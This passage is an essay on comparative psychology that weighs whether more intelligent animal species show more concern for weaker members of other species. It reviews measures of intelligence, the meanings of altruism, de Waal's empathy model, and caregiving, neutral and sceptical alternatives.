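# Do More Intelligent Animals Show More Concern for Other Species?

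## What the question asks and how animals can test it

Animals of many species sometimes help members of other species, and sometimes hurt them for no obvious gain. Observers have seen humpback whales break up killer whale attacks on seals, and have seen dolphins kill porpoises and leave the bodies uneaten. Such reports bear on the idea in moral psychology that greater intelligence brings greater concern for weaker beings. Intelligence here means skill at learning, planning and solving new problems. An animal shows concern when another's distress or need moves it to act for the other's benefit.

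The testable hypothesis is that, among non-human species, the more intelligent ones show more concern for weaker members of other species. "Weaker" covers any animal that cannot readily defend itself against the one that helps or harms it, such as an orphan or an injured seal. Given similar opportunities, more intelligent species should help such animals more often than less intelligent species do, and should less often hurt them beyond what food or safety requires. The hypothesis fails if species of modest intelligence help just as much, or if the most intelligent species also do the most needless harm. Because it describes a tendency, a single example of kindness or cruelty cannot establish or refute it.

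### Why test the idea on animals

Humans are a poor test because their kindness to animals has too many sources. Someone who takes an injured hedgehog to a vet may pity it, but may also be obeying a law against cruelty or a religious teaching, and must be able to pay the vet. Societies that differ in schooling also tend to differ in wealth and law, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of intelligence.

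The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* explains that, apart from money and law, people may be moved to help by a desire to do their duty, obey God or follow the norms of their culture for its own sake. These desires aren't selfish, but they aren't desires for the good of the one being helped either. To show that a person helped out of concern, a researcher would have to rule out every norm that might have prompted the act. The entry concludes that defenders of human altruism have not begun to do this.

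According to *Why help others?* (Chen, Han and Yin, 2023), one reason to study rodents, non-human primates and very young children together is that none of them lives by strict and clear cultural rules. Animals' behavior can still be hard to interpret, because they cannot report their motives and many captive animals have learned that keepers give them treats for handing things over.

### How to compare intelligence across species

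The most direct method is to give many species the same problem. MacLean, Hare and colleagues, in *The Evolution of Self-Control* (2014), tested 567 animals of 36 species on two tasks. In the cylinder task, an animal first learns to take food from an opaque tube through its open end. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube, and the animal must still go round to the end instead of bumping into the wall as it tries to reach the visible food. In the A-not-B task, the animal finds food in container A three times, watches the experimenter move the food to container B, and must then search B. Absolute brain volume predicted scores across species better than brain volume corrected for body size. However, the Asian elephant had the largest brain in the sample and the lowest score on the A-not-B task.

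Results from the crow family weaken the pattern further. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, repeated the cylinder task with three species from this family. Five ravens succeeded on all ten of their trials, matching the chimpanzees' perfect score with brains roughly 26 times smaller. Jackdaws averaged 97 per cent and gorillas 94.4, although a gorilla's brain is more than 90 times the size of a jackdaw's. This does not prove that ravens are as intelligent as chimpanzees, because two species that both reach the maximum on an easy test may differ widely on a harder one. The birds had also handled transparent objects since they were young, an advantage that some other species in the comparison may have lacked.

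What such tests measure is also uncertain. Dunbar and Shultz (2025), in *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, reanalysed five tasks that earlier researchers had presented as tests of inhibition. The tasks fell into two clusters, with the A-not-B task and waiting for a larger reward in one, and three tasks about reaching around barriers or ignoring a misleading cup in the other. If all five measured one ability, species that did well on one task should have done well on the rest.

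Any one behavioural task has been tested in only a few dozen species, so researchers often measure the brain instead. The simplest measure is brain mass, but larger animals tend to have larger brains. The encephalization quotient (EQ) is meant to correct for this by dividing an animal's brain mass by the mass expected for its body size, so an EQ of 2 means a brain twice as heavy as expected. A third measure is the number of neurons, either in the whole brain or in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that handles much of perception and planning in mammals.

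These figures do not agree. The table compares two large-brained mammals with humans, included as a familiar reference point. The numbers come from studies of one African elephant's brain (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014, *The elephant brain in numbers*) and of ten long-finned pilot whales, a large species in the dolphin family (Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues, 2014, *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*).

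| Species | Brain mass | EQ | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 1.3 | 5.6 billion |
| Long-finned pilot whale | about 3.6 kg | 2.39 | 37.2 billion |
| Human | about 1.5 kg | 7 to 8 | 16.3 billion |

Each species comes first in one column, the elephant for brain weight, the human for EQ and the pilot whale for cortical neurons. Even "number of neurons" is ambiguous. The elephant has 257 billion in its whole brain, three times the human total, but 97.5 per cent of them are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that the elephant needs so many there to manage its trunk and its low-frequency calls.

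They also took their result as support for the view that the number of neurons in the cortex accounts for human mental superiority. Five months later, the pilot whale count came to more than twice the human figure in the table, or almost twice the higher human count that Mortensen and colleagues used. EQ is no better as a measure of intelligence, since capuchin monkeys have a higher EQ than great apes but behave less flexibly. Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues (2025), in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, point out that neuron numbers rise with body mass in birds and mammals, so a high count doesn't necessarily mean exceptional ability.

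Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, reject placing species on a single scale of intelligence. They argue that an animal's thinking is bound up with its particular senses and limbs, and that the abilities psychologists look for are mostly human ones. This is a serious objection to fine rankings. Nobody can say with confidence whether a dolphin is more intelligent than a chimpanzee, so no conclusion about concern for other species should rest on the answer. The objection is much weaker against coarse comparisons, such as between great apes and mice, where many different tests can give the same ranking. Where behaviour and brain measurements conflict, behaviour deserves more weight because it at least shows an animal solving a problem.

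### Two meanings of altruism

Concern is harder to define than intelligence, partly because biologists and psychologists use "altruism" to mean different things. In biology, an organism acts altruistically if its behaviour lowers its own fitness, roughly the number of descendants it will leave, and raises the fitness of another. This definition does not mention the mind, so a plant could in principle satisfy it. Psychological altruism is the motive of wanting another to fare well as an end in itself, not as a means to a reward.

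An animal can be a psychological altruist without being a biological one, and vice versa. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson. Natural selection might give a parent a sincere desire for its offspring's welfare. That parent would be a psychological altruist, but a biologist would not class its care as altruism because the care would usually raise the parent's own fitness. Conversely, a worker ant that risks its life for a trapped nestmate can be a biological altruist, because it lowers its own fitness, whether or not it wants anything.

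The hypothesis is about motive, and knowing why a behaviour evolved does not tell us what motivates an animal on a particular occasion. Nursing evolved because it keeps a mother's own young alive. That explains why a mother who nurses an orphan of another species has the impulse, but not whether she is responding to the orphan's hunger, to the discomfort of unused milk or to a smell that sets off nursing automatically. According to the encyclopedia, Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz propose that a desire for another's good can arise as an accidental by-product of evolution and still count as altruistic. An animal can also give up a great deal to help another without having a kind motive.

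Some animals may help others without any desire for their welfare. Filip Gęsiarz and Molly Crockett, whose work the encyclopedia also describes, argue that an action can persist because it brought rewards earlier in an individual's life or because it served the individual's ancestors.

### From shared feeling to fitted help

Several steps lie between indifference and deliberate rescue, and an animal may take one without taking the next. The lowest is emotional contagion, in which one individual catches another's emotional state, as when newborn babies cry because they hear other babies crying. *Investigating Empathy-Like Responding to Conspecifics’ Distress in Pet Dogs* (2016) describes contagion as the common denominator of all empathic processes and notes that it does not require self-awareness.

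Contagion alone does not produce help, because an animal upset by another's cries can end its own discomfort by walking away. *Social contagion of pain and fear results in opposite social behaviors* (2024), which pools rodent experiments, found that catching another's pain and catching another's fear lead to opposite social behaviours. When an upset animal does help, it may want company or relief from its own distress. Chen and colleagues list both as alternatives to concern in explaining why rodents, primates and small children help.

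Concern begins when an animal acts to relieve another's trouble and not merely its own discomfort. Perspective-taking adds a representation of what the other sees, knows, wants or feels. Targeted helping, which is help fitted to the other's particular need, draws on some understanding of the situation as well as a readiness to act. Orangutan mothers give a clear example within a species. *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour* (Kopp, Kanngiesser and colleagues, 2024) describes how a mother will bend a tree or use her body as a bridge so that her infant can cross a gap. She helps only when the infant cannot cross alone, adjusts her help to its ability, and may hold her position for several minutes. In an experiment covered in the same review, chimpanzees often passed a partner the right tool from a set when they could see the partner's task, but chose at random when they could not.

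In the layered model of empathy, the more demanding abilities build on contagion, but an animal can have some of these abilities without the others. *The emergence of human prosociality* (2014), a review of research on children, distinguishes knowing how another feels from caring how the other feels, and holds that only caring supplies a motive to improve the other's situation. A hunter or a bully can use the same knowledge to do harm. This distinction is central to the question because intelligence could easily improve an animal's grasp of what another needs, but it is much less obvious that it should make the animal care.

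### When a rescue counts

Animals don't need large brains to give help that fits a victim's problem. In *Ants, Cataglyphis cursor, Use Precisely Directed Rescue Behavior to Free Entrapped Relatives* (2009), Nowbahari, Scohier and colleagues snared ants with nylon thread, held them partly under sand and watched how groups of five nestmates responded. The free ants directed their efforts precisely at releasing the victim and helped only members of their own colony. According to *Transcriptional predictors of rescue behaviour in ants* (2026), researchers have found rescue in 25 ant species. That paper counts behavior as rescue if the victim is in danger, the response fits the victim's situation, the helper bears a cost or risk, and the helper gets no direct benefit. Ants can meet all four requirements, so meeting them does not by itself establish concern.

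A case is evidence of concern for other species only if the helper recognises that the recipient belongs to another species. An animal that mistakes another species' young for its own is showing parental care. Recognition is hard to prove, but a helper that greets, feeds or handles the recipient differently from its own kind has probably noticed the difference.

The act must also serve the recipient's need. *Do They Know What They Are Doing?* (2024), another ant study, points out that approaching or touching an injured animal is not enough to count as rescue in general. Kopp and colleagues set a stricter standard for prosocial behaviour, which they define as voluntary and intentional acts that benefit another. They exclude failed attempts, which keeps researchers from guessing at intentions. This is too strict for judging motive, because a failed attempt can also show what an animal was trying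 to do. When a female chimpanzee was caught in a snare, a male broke the sapling that held it, pulled at the stick without success, and finally worked at the noose with his teeth until it fell off. His changes of method would have been good evidence of a goal even if the noose had stayed on.

Finally, no simpler response should explain the behaviour equally well. This follows Morgan's canon, a rule against crediting animals with higher mental processes where lower ones suffice. Experiments on helping show why this caution is needed. Capuchin monkeys returned out-of-reach objects to people when a reward was on offer, whether or not the person was reaching for them. In another experiment, chimpanzees seemed generous when they pulled out a peg that released food to a neighbour. In a follow-up, chimpanzees rarely pulled the peg, and did so no more often when it helped the neighbour than in control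 conditions. The follow-up team concluded that the animals had simply been drawn to handle a moving object.

A good experiment therefore compares what an animal does when another needs help with what it does when the other is absent or needs nothing. Field observers usually cannot arrange this. They publish rare rescues as single case reports, and the best substitute for a control is many encounters in which the animal helps only when help is needed. The risk or effort an animal accepts to help is useful evidence of how strong its motive is, but an animal can also show concern when helping is easy and safe.

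### When harm counts

Predation is weak evidence about an animal's concern for other species. A killer whale would have to eat even if the distress of seals troubled it. An attack on a predator near the animal's young is weak evidence too. Aggression can even be a form of help. Kopp and colleagues count an attack on a predator as prosocial when its purpose is to protect another individual.

Harm is more informative when the victim is no threat and the attacker does not eat it, or when the attacker prolongs a death it could have made quick. Here too, the attacker should recognise the victim as another species, and researchers must first rule out simpler explanations. The attacker may be removing a competitor for food, practising a hunting skill, or continuing a chase triggered by movement rather than hunger.

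Even then, needless harm is not necessarily malicious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler, who observed that revenge can make people want another person to suffer for its own sake. Showing that a dolphin has such a desire would take far more evidence than the fact that it killed a porpoise. But indifference, even without malice, counts against the hypothesis. If intelligence brings concern, the victim's distress should hold an intelligent attacker back at least some of the time.

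The distinction between function and motive applies to harm as well as help. If tormenting a small animal trains a young hunter, that would explain why the behaviour evolved, but not whether the victim's distress matters to the hunter. Anyone who excuses cruelty because it serves an evolved purpose must, to be consistent, also discount rescues that serve one.

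## The view that intelligence widens concern

### Darwin on sympathy and reason

Charles Darwin thought that concern for other species comes late in the growth of a mind. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he argued that any animal with strong social instincts would inevitably acquire a conscience once its intellect came close to the human level. Social instincts make an animal enjoy company and feel some sympathy for its companions, and intellect adds memory and reflection. Hunger and anger fade once satisfied, but the social instinct persists, so a reflective animal that had deserted a companion would look back with regret. Darwin gave the example of a swallow that migrates late in the autumn and leaves its nestlings to die. He wrote that the bird would feel an agony of remorse if it could not stop picturing them.

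Darwin also thought that reason extends sympathy to more individuals. In animals, he argued, sympathy reaches only members of the same community, not the whole species, and much the same was true of early human tribes. But as tribes merged into larger communities, "the simplest reason would tell each individual" to extend his sympathies to fellow citizens he had never met. After that, only an artificial barrier kept people from extending their sympathies to every nation. Sympathy for animals was "one of the latest moral acquisitions". Darwin imagined that an ape judging itself fairly could claim to risk its life for its troop and look after orphans, but would have to admit that it could not even conceive of a disinterested love for all living creatures.

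The historical part of this argument rests on poor evidence. Darwin treated travellers' stories about "savages" as a record of earlier moral stages, a ranking of peoples that anthropologists have long abandoned. He also attributed much of the widening of concern to habit, teaching and public opinion, so a clever animal without these might be no kinder to other species than a less clever one. His own examples of sympathy between species suggest that familiarity matters more than intellect. One dog licked a sick cat, a great friend of his, whenever he passed her. A small monkey at the Zoological Gardens was terrified of the baboon that shared its compartment, but when the baboon attacked their keeper, who was the monkey's friend, the monkey screamed and bit the baboon until the man could escape.

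Darwin also did not think that intellect settles what a conscience will approve of. He suggested that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, as worker bees do. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick replied in 1872 that "a superior bee" would look for a milder solution. His reply expresses a stronger form of the view, that intelligence softens conduct whatever instincts an animal starts with. Darwin doubted this, and answered in his second edition that many human societies had dealt with the same problem partly by killing infant girls. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, he also contrasted his theory with John Stuart Mill's, which seemed to derive ethics from human intellect instead of animal instinct. Darwin therefore supports only the claim that intelligence can extend sympathy in animals that already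 have it.

### The layered model of empathy

Darwin did not explain how one animal comes to share another's feelings, but the primatologist Frans de Waal offers a mechanism in *Putting the Altruism Back into Altruism* (2008). He and the psychologist Stephanie Preston had proposed in 2002 that when one individual attends to another's state, its brain automatically activates the representations it uses for similar states of its own. An animal that watches a companion in pain thus begins to respond partly as if it were in pain itself. De Waal compares the full model to a Russian doll, with this matching process at the centre and more demanding abilities built around it.

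The matching process produces emotional contagion, and there is evidence of contagion well beyond large-brained animals. Mice respond more strongly to pain when they see a cagemate in pain, but not when they see a stranger in pain. In experiments from the 1960s, monkeys refused to pull a chain for food if it also gave a companion an electric shock. De Waal accepts that the monkeys may only have been avoiding an unpleasant feeling. Contagion can be self-centred. When a punished infant rhesus monkey keeps screaming, other infants embrace it or pile on top of it, apparently to calm themselves.

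The next layer requires an animal to tell its own feelings from another's, so that it can attend to the one in trouble instead of seeking comfort for the distress it has caught. De Waal calls this sympathetic concern, and his main evidence is consolation, in which a bystander comforts an animal that has just been in a fight. Chimpanzee bystanders approach victims more often than aggressors, and victims of serious attacks more often than victims of mild ones. De Waal and a colleague found no consolation in macaques when they used the same method. Another researcher found that macaque mothers did not comfort even their own young after a fight.

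The clearest link in the model between large brains and concern is the self-other distinction. Researchers cannot observe this distinction directly, so de Waal uses mirror self-recognition as a sign of it. In the standard test, an animal must find a mark on its own body that it can see only in a mirror. Children who recognise themselves in mirrors also show more advanced empathy, even after researchers allow for age. Apes, dolphins and elephants have passed the test. The abstract of de Waal's Santa Fe Institute talk, *Prosocial Primates*, links the higher forms of empathy to a sharp self-other distinction that only these animals and humans over the age of two have.

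In the outermost layer, perspective-taking combines with emotional engagement to make targeted helping possible. At Arnhem Zoo in the Netherlands, a chimpanzee named Krom spent more than ten minutes trying to pull a tyre with water in it off a horizontal log, but six or more heavy tyres hung in front of it. After she gave up, Jakie, a seven-year-old she had once looked after, pushed the other tyres off one by one. He then carried the one with water in it to her upright, so that none spilled. Jakie seems to have understood what Krom wanted, not merely that she was frustrated. De Waal concedes that such anecdotes are open to more than one interpretation.

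Perspective-taking should matter most when the animal in need belongs to another species. In matching, the observer reads the other's state through its own body and experience, which works best between similar animals and can mislead the observer about a creature with different needs. Dolphins, for instance, hold sick companions near the surface, where they can breathe. If a current carried a dog out to sea, the dog would need air, as a dolphin would, but unlike a dolphin it would also need to reach land. A dolphin that knew only what relieves other dolphins might hold the dog up in open water until it died of cold, while one that could represent the dog's own situation might push it towards the beach.

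There is a limit to how far intelligence can widen concern. According to key points from de Waal and Preston's 2017 review, which Deric Bownds (2017) reproduced on his blog, even perspective-taking begins with the observer's own representations of the other's state, which may match that state incompletely or inaccurately. If so, animals should find it easiest to help other species with troubles they can suffer themselves, such as pain or suffocation.

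The core mechanism is also biased. De Waal reports that empathy is stronger towards familiar, similar and cooperative individuals, and that strangers can suppress it. On its own, this mechanism would keep concern focused mainly on relatives and partners. But he argues that a motive can extend beyond the function for which it evolved. Animals seek sex without having offspring in mind, and a tendency to help relatives and partners can likewise extend to others. He mentions people who send money to the victims of distant disasters, and a bonobo that tried to help an injured bird.

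### Singer's argument from reasoning

In *The Expanding Circle*, the philosopher Peter Singer (1981) gives intelligence a more direct role. He compares reasoning to stepping onto an escalator whose top is out of sight. The people who first cut notches in sticks to keep count did not know that counting would lead to square roots and irrational numbers, but each step followed logically from earlier ones.

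Singer thinks ethics developed in a similar way. Early humans already helped their relatives and those who returned favours. Once they could talk, they could ask one another to justify what they did. Someone who takes other people's nuts but lets nobody take hers must give a reason that the whole group can accept, and her own benefit is not enough. She might say that she deserves more because she is a great warrior, but then she must allow the same share to anyone who fights as well, and accept less if her skill declines.

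A person who reasons like this has accepted that her interests do not matter more just because they are hers. She can then ask why her society's interests should matter more than another society's, and "because it is mine" fails as an answer for the same reason. Singer asks the same question about species and concludes that moral concern should extend to every being that can feel pleasure or pain.

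Singer gives a historical example of the process. France once confiscated the property of foreigners who died owning land there. The National Assembly abolished the rule in 1790 as contrary to human brotherhood. The Napoleonic Code then extended this protection only to citizens of countries that gave the French the same protection, and in 1819 France dropped that condition. These changes fit Singer's account, although a country that wanted foreign trade and investment might have made them too.

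No known non-human animal reasons in the way this argument requires. Singer himself writes that, as far as anyone can tell, no non-human society has turned its social habits into a system of rules backed by shared judgments. A dog can be friendly to one visitor and hostile to the next, and nobody asks it to explain why. To begin reasoning in this way, an animal would need to judge particular acts by general rules and live among others who could challenge it to defend its conduct. An ape can solve hard problems without ever facing such a challenge.

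An animal that can reason a little need not be even slightly impartial. Singer repeats a report that baboons stay away from a thicket if four hunters enter and three leave, but lose track when the numbers are larger. This ability has not given baboons even a partial understanding of irrational numbers. Similarly, a chimpanzee that reasons better than a monkey need not be any more impartial. Singer's argument could therefore be sound even if intelligent animals were no kinder than others, and evidence of kindness in dolphins would not show that it was sound.

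### What the view predicts

Under de Waal's model, rats should catch the distress of other rats, especially familiar ones, and may act to end it. They should seldom adjust their help to a need unlike their own, and should rarely help other species. Rats' motives for freeing trapped companions therefore matter. Newen (2026), in *Animal empathy reconsidered*, describes this behaviour as highly debated.

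If intelligence widens concern, apes, dolphins and elephants should sometimes help strangers of other species and adapt that help to what the victim needs. Given similar opportunities, they should do this more often than rats or monkeys. They should also sometimes refrain from harming an animal when they can tell it is distressed, at least if they don't need to eat it or drive it off.

If less intelligent species helped other species as much as more intelligent ones do, or if large-brained animals often caused needless harm, that would count against both this view and the general hypothesis. It would also count against this view if large-brained animals helped other species only when the recipient was an infant or a long-time companion, because parental care or friendship would then explain the help.

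One part of the expected order looks doubtful, because comforting others does not seem to follow brain size closely. *Caring animals and the ways we wrong them* (Benz-Schwarzburg and Wrage, 2023) lists studies that report consolation in dogs, members of the crow family and voles, as well as in apes, dolphins and elephants. Voles, which are small rodents, appear to do something that de Waal could not find in macaques, whose brains are far larger. However, these studies mostly concern help within a species, and a vole may need less understanding to comfort a cagemate than a chimpanzee needs to bring another a tyre full of water.

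Defenders of the view also have to accept that some evidence could count against it. Because chimpanzees sometimes kill one another brutally, de Waal infers that they can suppress their empathy, and he adds that occasional violence does not show that a species lacks it. That is reasonable if the question is whether chimpanzees are capable of empathy, but the hypothesis here is about how often animals help and harm. Defenders make it untestable if they attribute every kind act to empathy and every cruel act to its suppression.

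### Does the ability to help bring the wish to help?

Helping a creature with unfamiliar needs takes perspective-taking, and more intelligent animals are probably better at it. This does not imply that they are more willing to help. Strong swimmers may save more drowning children than weak swimmers do because they are more able to, but we do not expect them to be kinder. Intelligent animals could likewise help more species than rats do without caring more about other species.

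In de Waal's model, the wish to help comes from the emotional core, and without it perspective-taking could lead to torture as easily as to help. Rats and mice share that core. Intelligence lets an animal target its help better, but the model gives no reason to think that it strengthens the wish to help. Knowing that another is in pain is evidently not enough to move us either. Adam Smith and Alexander Bain held that the sight of suffering moves us by reviving memories of our own pain. Darwin objected that any sufferer should then move us about equally, whereas we feel far more for someone we love than for someone to whom we are indifferent.

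Experiments on chimpanzees support the same point within a single species. De Waal (2007), in *With a Little Help from a Friend*, describes work by Felix Warneken and colleagues at a sanctuary in Uganda. When a person reached in vain for a stick, chimpanzees handed it over whether or not they got a reward, and still did so when they had to climb a couple of metres first. They hardly knew the people, though they may have learned to help humans in general because humans fed and housed them. In two earlier experiments by other teams, chimpanzees had ignored chances to benefit another chimpanzee while getting food for themselves. De Waal replies that humans can easily create situations in which apes attend only to their own interests. If he is right, chimpanzees with much the same understanding help in one situation and not in another, so understanding alone is not enough to make them willing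 to help.

The self-other distinction is a better link between intelligence and motive, because an animal that recognizes distress as another's can turn from soothing itself to helping the other. But it could also ignore the distress because it belongs to another. Which it does depends on whether it already cares about the other. Singer raises a similar difficulty for his own argument when he cites David Hume, who held that reason can direct existing desires but cannot create new ones.

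The most defensible version of the view is therefore that intelligence lets an animal apply the concern it already has more widely. To find out whether intelligence also strengthens that concern, researchers would have to compare how species respond when another animal needs help that takes little understanding to give. If rats or dogs respond as readily as apes do, apes' more impressive rescues are evidence of skill rather than greater concern.

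## Three rival views: caregiving, neutral intelligence and doubt about the evidence

### The caregiving view

If intelligence mostly gives animals the skill to help, the wish to help must come from somewhere else. Several biologists and psychologists trace it to parental care. A mammal that ignored its crying young would leave few descendants, so natural selection favoured parents that found such cries hard to ignore. On this view, concern should depend on how a species raises its young, and a small-brained animal that rears helpless infants could show more concern than a cleverer animal that does not.

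The psychologist Stephanie Preston has proposed a mechanism based on how rats, mice and monkeys look after their offspring, and *Stress leads to prosocial action in immediate need situations* sets out its main steps. Adults tend to avoid newborns at first. Giving birth switches a mother from avoidance to approach, and spending time near infants can do the same for females that have never bred, and even for males. The brain circuits responsible largely overlap with those for motivation and reward. The medial preoptic area, part of the hypothalamus, is critical for retrieving stray infants. Once these circuits favour approach, an adult may also retrieve and protect distressed young that are not its own.

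The response therefore depends on both the infant's cues and the adult's readiness to react. The cues include appearance as well as cries. According to *Altruistic responses to the most vulnerable involve sensorimotor processes*, people pay more attention to babies, and to adults with childlike features, than to more mature-looking individuals, and are more inclined to help them.

Hormones and upbringing both affect an adult's readiness to give care. *Oxytocin and the Neurobiology of Prosocial Behavior* reports that a mother's production of the hormone oxytocin changes during pregnancy, and that women respond more to infant crying after taking it through the nose. The philosopher Wrage (2022), in *Caring animals and care ethics*, cites findings that orphaned bonobos console others less often than bonobos raised by their mothers, and that rhesus monkeys and rodents that received little parental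 care give less care to their own young.

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from comparing animals within one species. *Female cats, but not males, adjust responsiveness to arousal* found that females, unlike males, respond differently depending on how agitated a kitten sounds. This difference is more plausibly explained by the fact that females raise the kittens than by greater intelligence. In *Sows’ Responses to Piglets in Distress*, a study on a farm in northern Italy, Collarini, Capponcelli and colleagues (2023) found that the calls of isolated piglets made mothers anxious, and that lactating sows reacted to piglets from other litters.

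This mechanism doesn't require the adult to check which species is calling. A response that evolved for an animal's own species can sometimes be triggered by another. Biologists call this spillover, and some use it to explain why humpback whales defend seals. In *Meet the Alloparents* (Natural History, 2009), the anthropologist Sarah Hrdy describes a neighbour's Jack Russell terrier that drove a mother cat away from her litter and nursed the kittens herself, perhaps after a false pregnancy. The kittens already had a mother and did not need the terrier, so a strong urge to give care can produce behaviour that looks like rescue but doesn't help anyone.

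Hrdy's main interest is allomaternal care, the care of young by group members other than the mother. In about 9 per cent of bird species and perhaps 3 per cent of mammals, these helpers also feed the young. In Costa Rica, magpie jays that have never bred often bring chicks more food than the parents do. The ornithologists David Ligon and Brent Burt suggest that this helping evolves in two steps. First, when young are helpless and slow-growing, natural selection favours parents that are very sensitive to begging. Then some benefit, such as a territory worth inheriting, keeps grown offspring at home, where they hear the begging and respond to it. Hrdy notes in support that such shared care is three times more likely to evolve in groups with helpless young than in those whose young soon fend for themselves.

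Hrdy thinks something similar made humans unusually considerate. Great ape mothers in the wild do not let others hold their infants. In her account, human ancestors who were already as clever as chimpanzees began to share infant care about 1.8 million years ago. An infant with several possible carers had to work out who was willing to help, so the infants best at reading moods were the best fed. Larger brains came later. Hrdy also points to marmosets, small-brained monkeys that share infant care and give food to others more readily than chimpanzees do.

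The historical part of this account is hard to test because fossils do not show who cared for infants, so Hrdy relies on evidence from living foragers and other primates. Her examples also show how selective care can be. Helpers often give food only when they do not need it themselves. A low-ranking female meerkat may be tolerated more readily if she nurses the dominant female's pups. Some dominant meerkats and marmosets kill their own daughters' young.

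Distress calls can also attract animals with no interest in helping. *Crocodile perception of distress in hominid baby cries* (2023) reports that Nile crocodiles approached recordings of crying bonobo, chimpanzee and human infants, and traces the strength of their response to particular acoustic features of the cries. Smithsonian Magazine's *Nile Crocodiles Recognize and React to the Sound of Crying Babies* describes the response as predatory, though some females may have reacted as mothers. Observers therefore need to see what an animal does when it reaches a crying infant before they can count its approach as evidence of care.

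### The neutral view

A second rival view is that intelligence makes an animal better at whatever it already wants to do. A clever animal will find better ways to save a companion or kill a competitor, depending on which it wants.

De Waal's work gives this view some support, even though he is the main source of the layered model of empathy. In *Empathy in Primates and Other Mammals* (2011), he calls perspective-taking secondary to the sharing of emotion. Deliberate cruelty, like the torture he warned of, depends on perspective-taking as much as targeted helping does. A cat can cause a mouse great pain without knowing it, but an animal that sets out to prolong pain must understand that its victim is suffering and what will keep it suffering. If so, greater intelligence makes new kinds of both harm and help possible.

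One theory of why primates became intelligent suggests the same thing. In *The Social Function of Intellect* (1976), the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey asked why apes can solve hard laboratory problems when finding food in the wild seems much easier. He answered that the hardest problems they face come from dealing with one another. To get ahead in its group, a primate must predict how its companions will react while they try to predict its reactions, rather as in chess.

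Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten developed the idea in the collection *Machiavellian Intelligence* (1988). They had watched a young male baboon come across an adult female who had just dug up a food plant. He looked around and screamed, though she had not touched him. His mother ran up and chased the female away, and he ate the food. In *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates* (2004), Byrne and Nadia Corp found that observers report more deception in primate species with a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain.

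De Waal himself recorded plenty of scheming among chimpanzees. His book *Chimpanzee Politics* describes how three adult males at a Dutch zoo competed for power over four years. A memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2025) describes one of them, Jeroen, as politically astute and able to use his popularity with the females to his advantage.

Even if primate intellect evolved through competition, an ape can use it for other purposes, just as a response that evolved for offspring can benefit a stranger, so these findings do not show that intelligent animals are selfish. Humphrey himself thought that sympathy tempers the selfishness of social animals. But the theory does undermine the assumption that the ability to understand others must have evolved for helping them. Hrdy makes a related point that chimpanzees, which are competitive and hostile to outsiders, did not become as considerate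 as humans, even though they would have gained from closer cooperation against their neighbours.

*What's so great about human intelligence?*, by the dolphin researcher Gregg (2022), objects to the unspoken assumption that intelligence is good. Chimpanzees notice when a rival cannot see a piece of food, and take it without giving away where it was. Dogs steal food when people are not looking. Humans have much more of the same ability, and some use it to lie or to lead cults. Gregg adds that even moral reasoning has helped societies justify war and genocide.

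Much of Gregg's argument concerns a different question, whether intelligence is good for the species that has it. He suggests, for example, that if crows came to understand causes as well as humans do, they too might invent technology that threatened their survival. A species could ruin itself and still be kind to other animals. His human examples also depend on language and culture, which makes them a poor guide to dolphins. The evidence about stolen food is more relevant, because it shows animals using what they know about another individual's view for their own benefit.

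Defenders of the neutral view can explain almost any behaviour after the fact. Whether a dolphin holds up a drowning dog or kills a porpoise, they can say it did what it wanted. To make the view testable, they have to predict which motives a species is likely to have from its diet, rivals and social life. If more intelligent species proved kinder to other animals across many different ways of life, that would count against the view, because intelligence would seem to affect what animals want as well as how well they get it.

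### The sceptical view

Sceptics doubt that observing animal behaviour can settle the question. They do not necessarily deny that animals feel concern, but they argue that behaviour described as concern usually has other possible explanations, and that observers often choose the most appealing one.

Their best-known principle is the canon that the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan set out in 1894, when much of the evidence about animal minds consisted of stories about clever pets. Morgan's fox terrier, Tony, could open a garden gate by putting his head under the latch and lifting it. Morgan had watched him learn to do this. Tony used to look out between the railings at various places, and one day he happened to raise the latch with his head. Over the following weeks he made fewer mistakes, until he went straight to the right spot. Trial and error was enough to explain the result, so Morgan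 saw no reason to conclude, as a visitor might have, that Tony understood latches.

The same reasoning applies to rescue. An animal with an impulse to attack whatever is closest to a screaming infant would often save infants from predators, even if it did not know they were in danger. Care can also continue when it no longer does any good. *Why Care* describes animals that keep carrying corpses long after the bodies have begun to decompose, despite the smell and other obvious signs of death. A leading explanation is that the carrying is a by-product of the bond between mother and infant. This shows that caring behaviour is a poor guide to whether an animal understands what another needs, although the mother may still have felt something for her infant when it was alive.

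Sceptics should be equally careful about cruelty. In *Can animals be evil?*, from Why Are We Here?, an interviewer recalls a chimpanzee that seized a small goat, carried it up a tree, wrung its neck and began poking out its eyes. The interviewer thought this looked cruel and even evil. The guest thought the chimpanzee was curious about what the creature was, and that only humans can be truly evil because they can deliberate and know the harm they are doing. The interviewer's description is consistent with both cruelty and curiosity.

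Morgan later added, however, that his canon does not rule out a higher process when there is independent evidence that the animal is capable of it. It is also not always clear which explanation is simpler. De Waal has argued that when closely related species behave alike in similar circumstances, it is simpler to assume similar mental processes than to assume that evolution produced the same behaviour in two different ways. This argument is stronger for chimpanzees than for whales or crows, which are much more distantly related to humans.

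Good experiments can also rule out particular explanations. Wrage describes a study of marmosets that help to raise young that are not their own. If they did so to impress the group or earn their place in it, they should have helped more when others could see them. Instead, they helped more when they were alone with the infants, which the researchers took as a sign of genuine concern for the infants' welfare. A sceptic could reply that an infant with only one adult nearby may direct all its begging at that adult. Researchers could test this by counting how often the infants beg. Scepticism is more useful when it leads to a further experiment like this than when no result could satisfy it.

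### Does concern require moral judgement?

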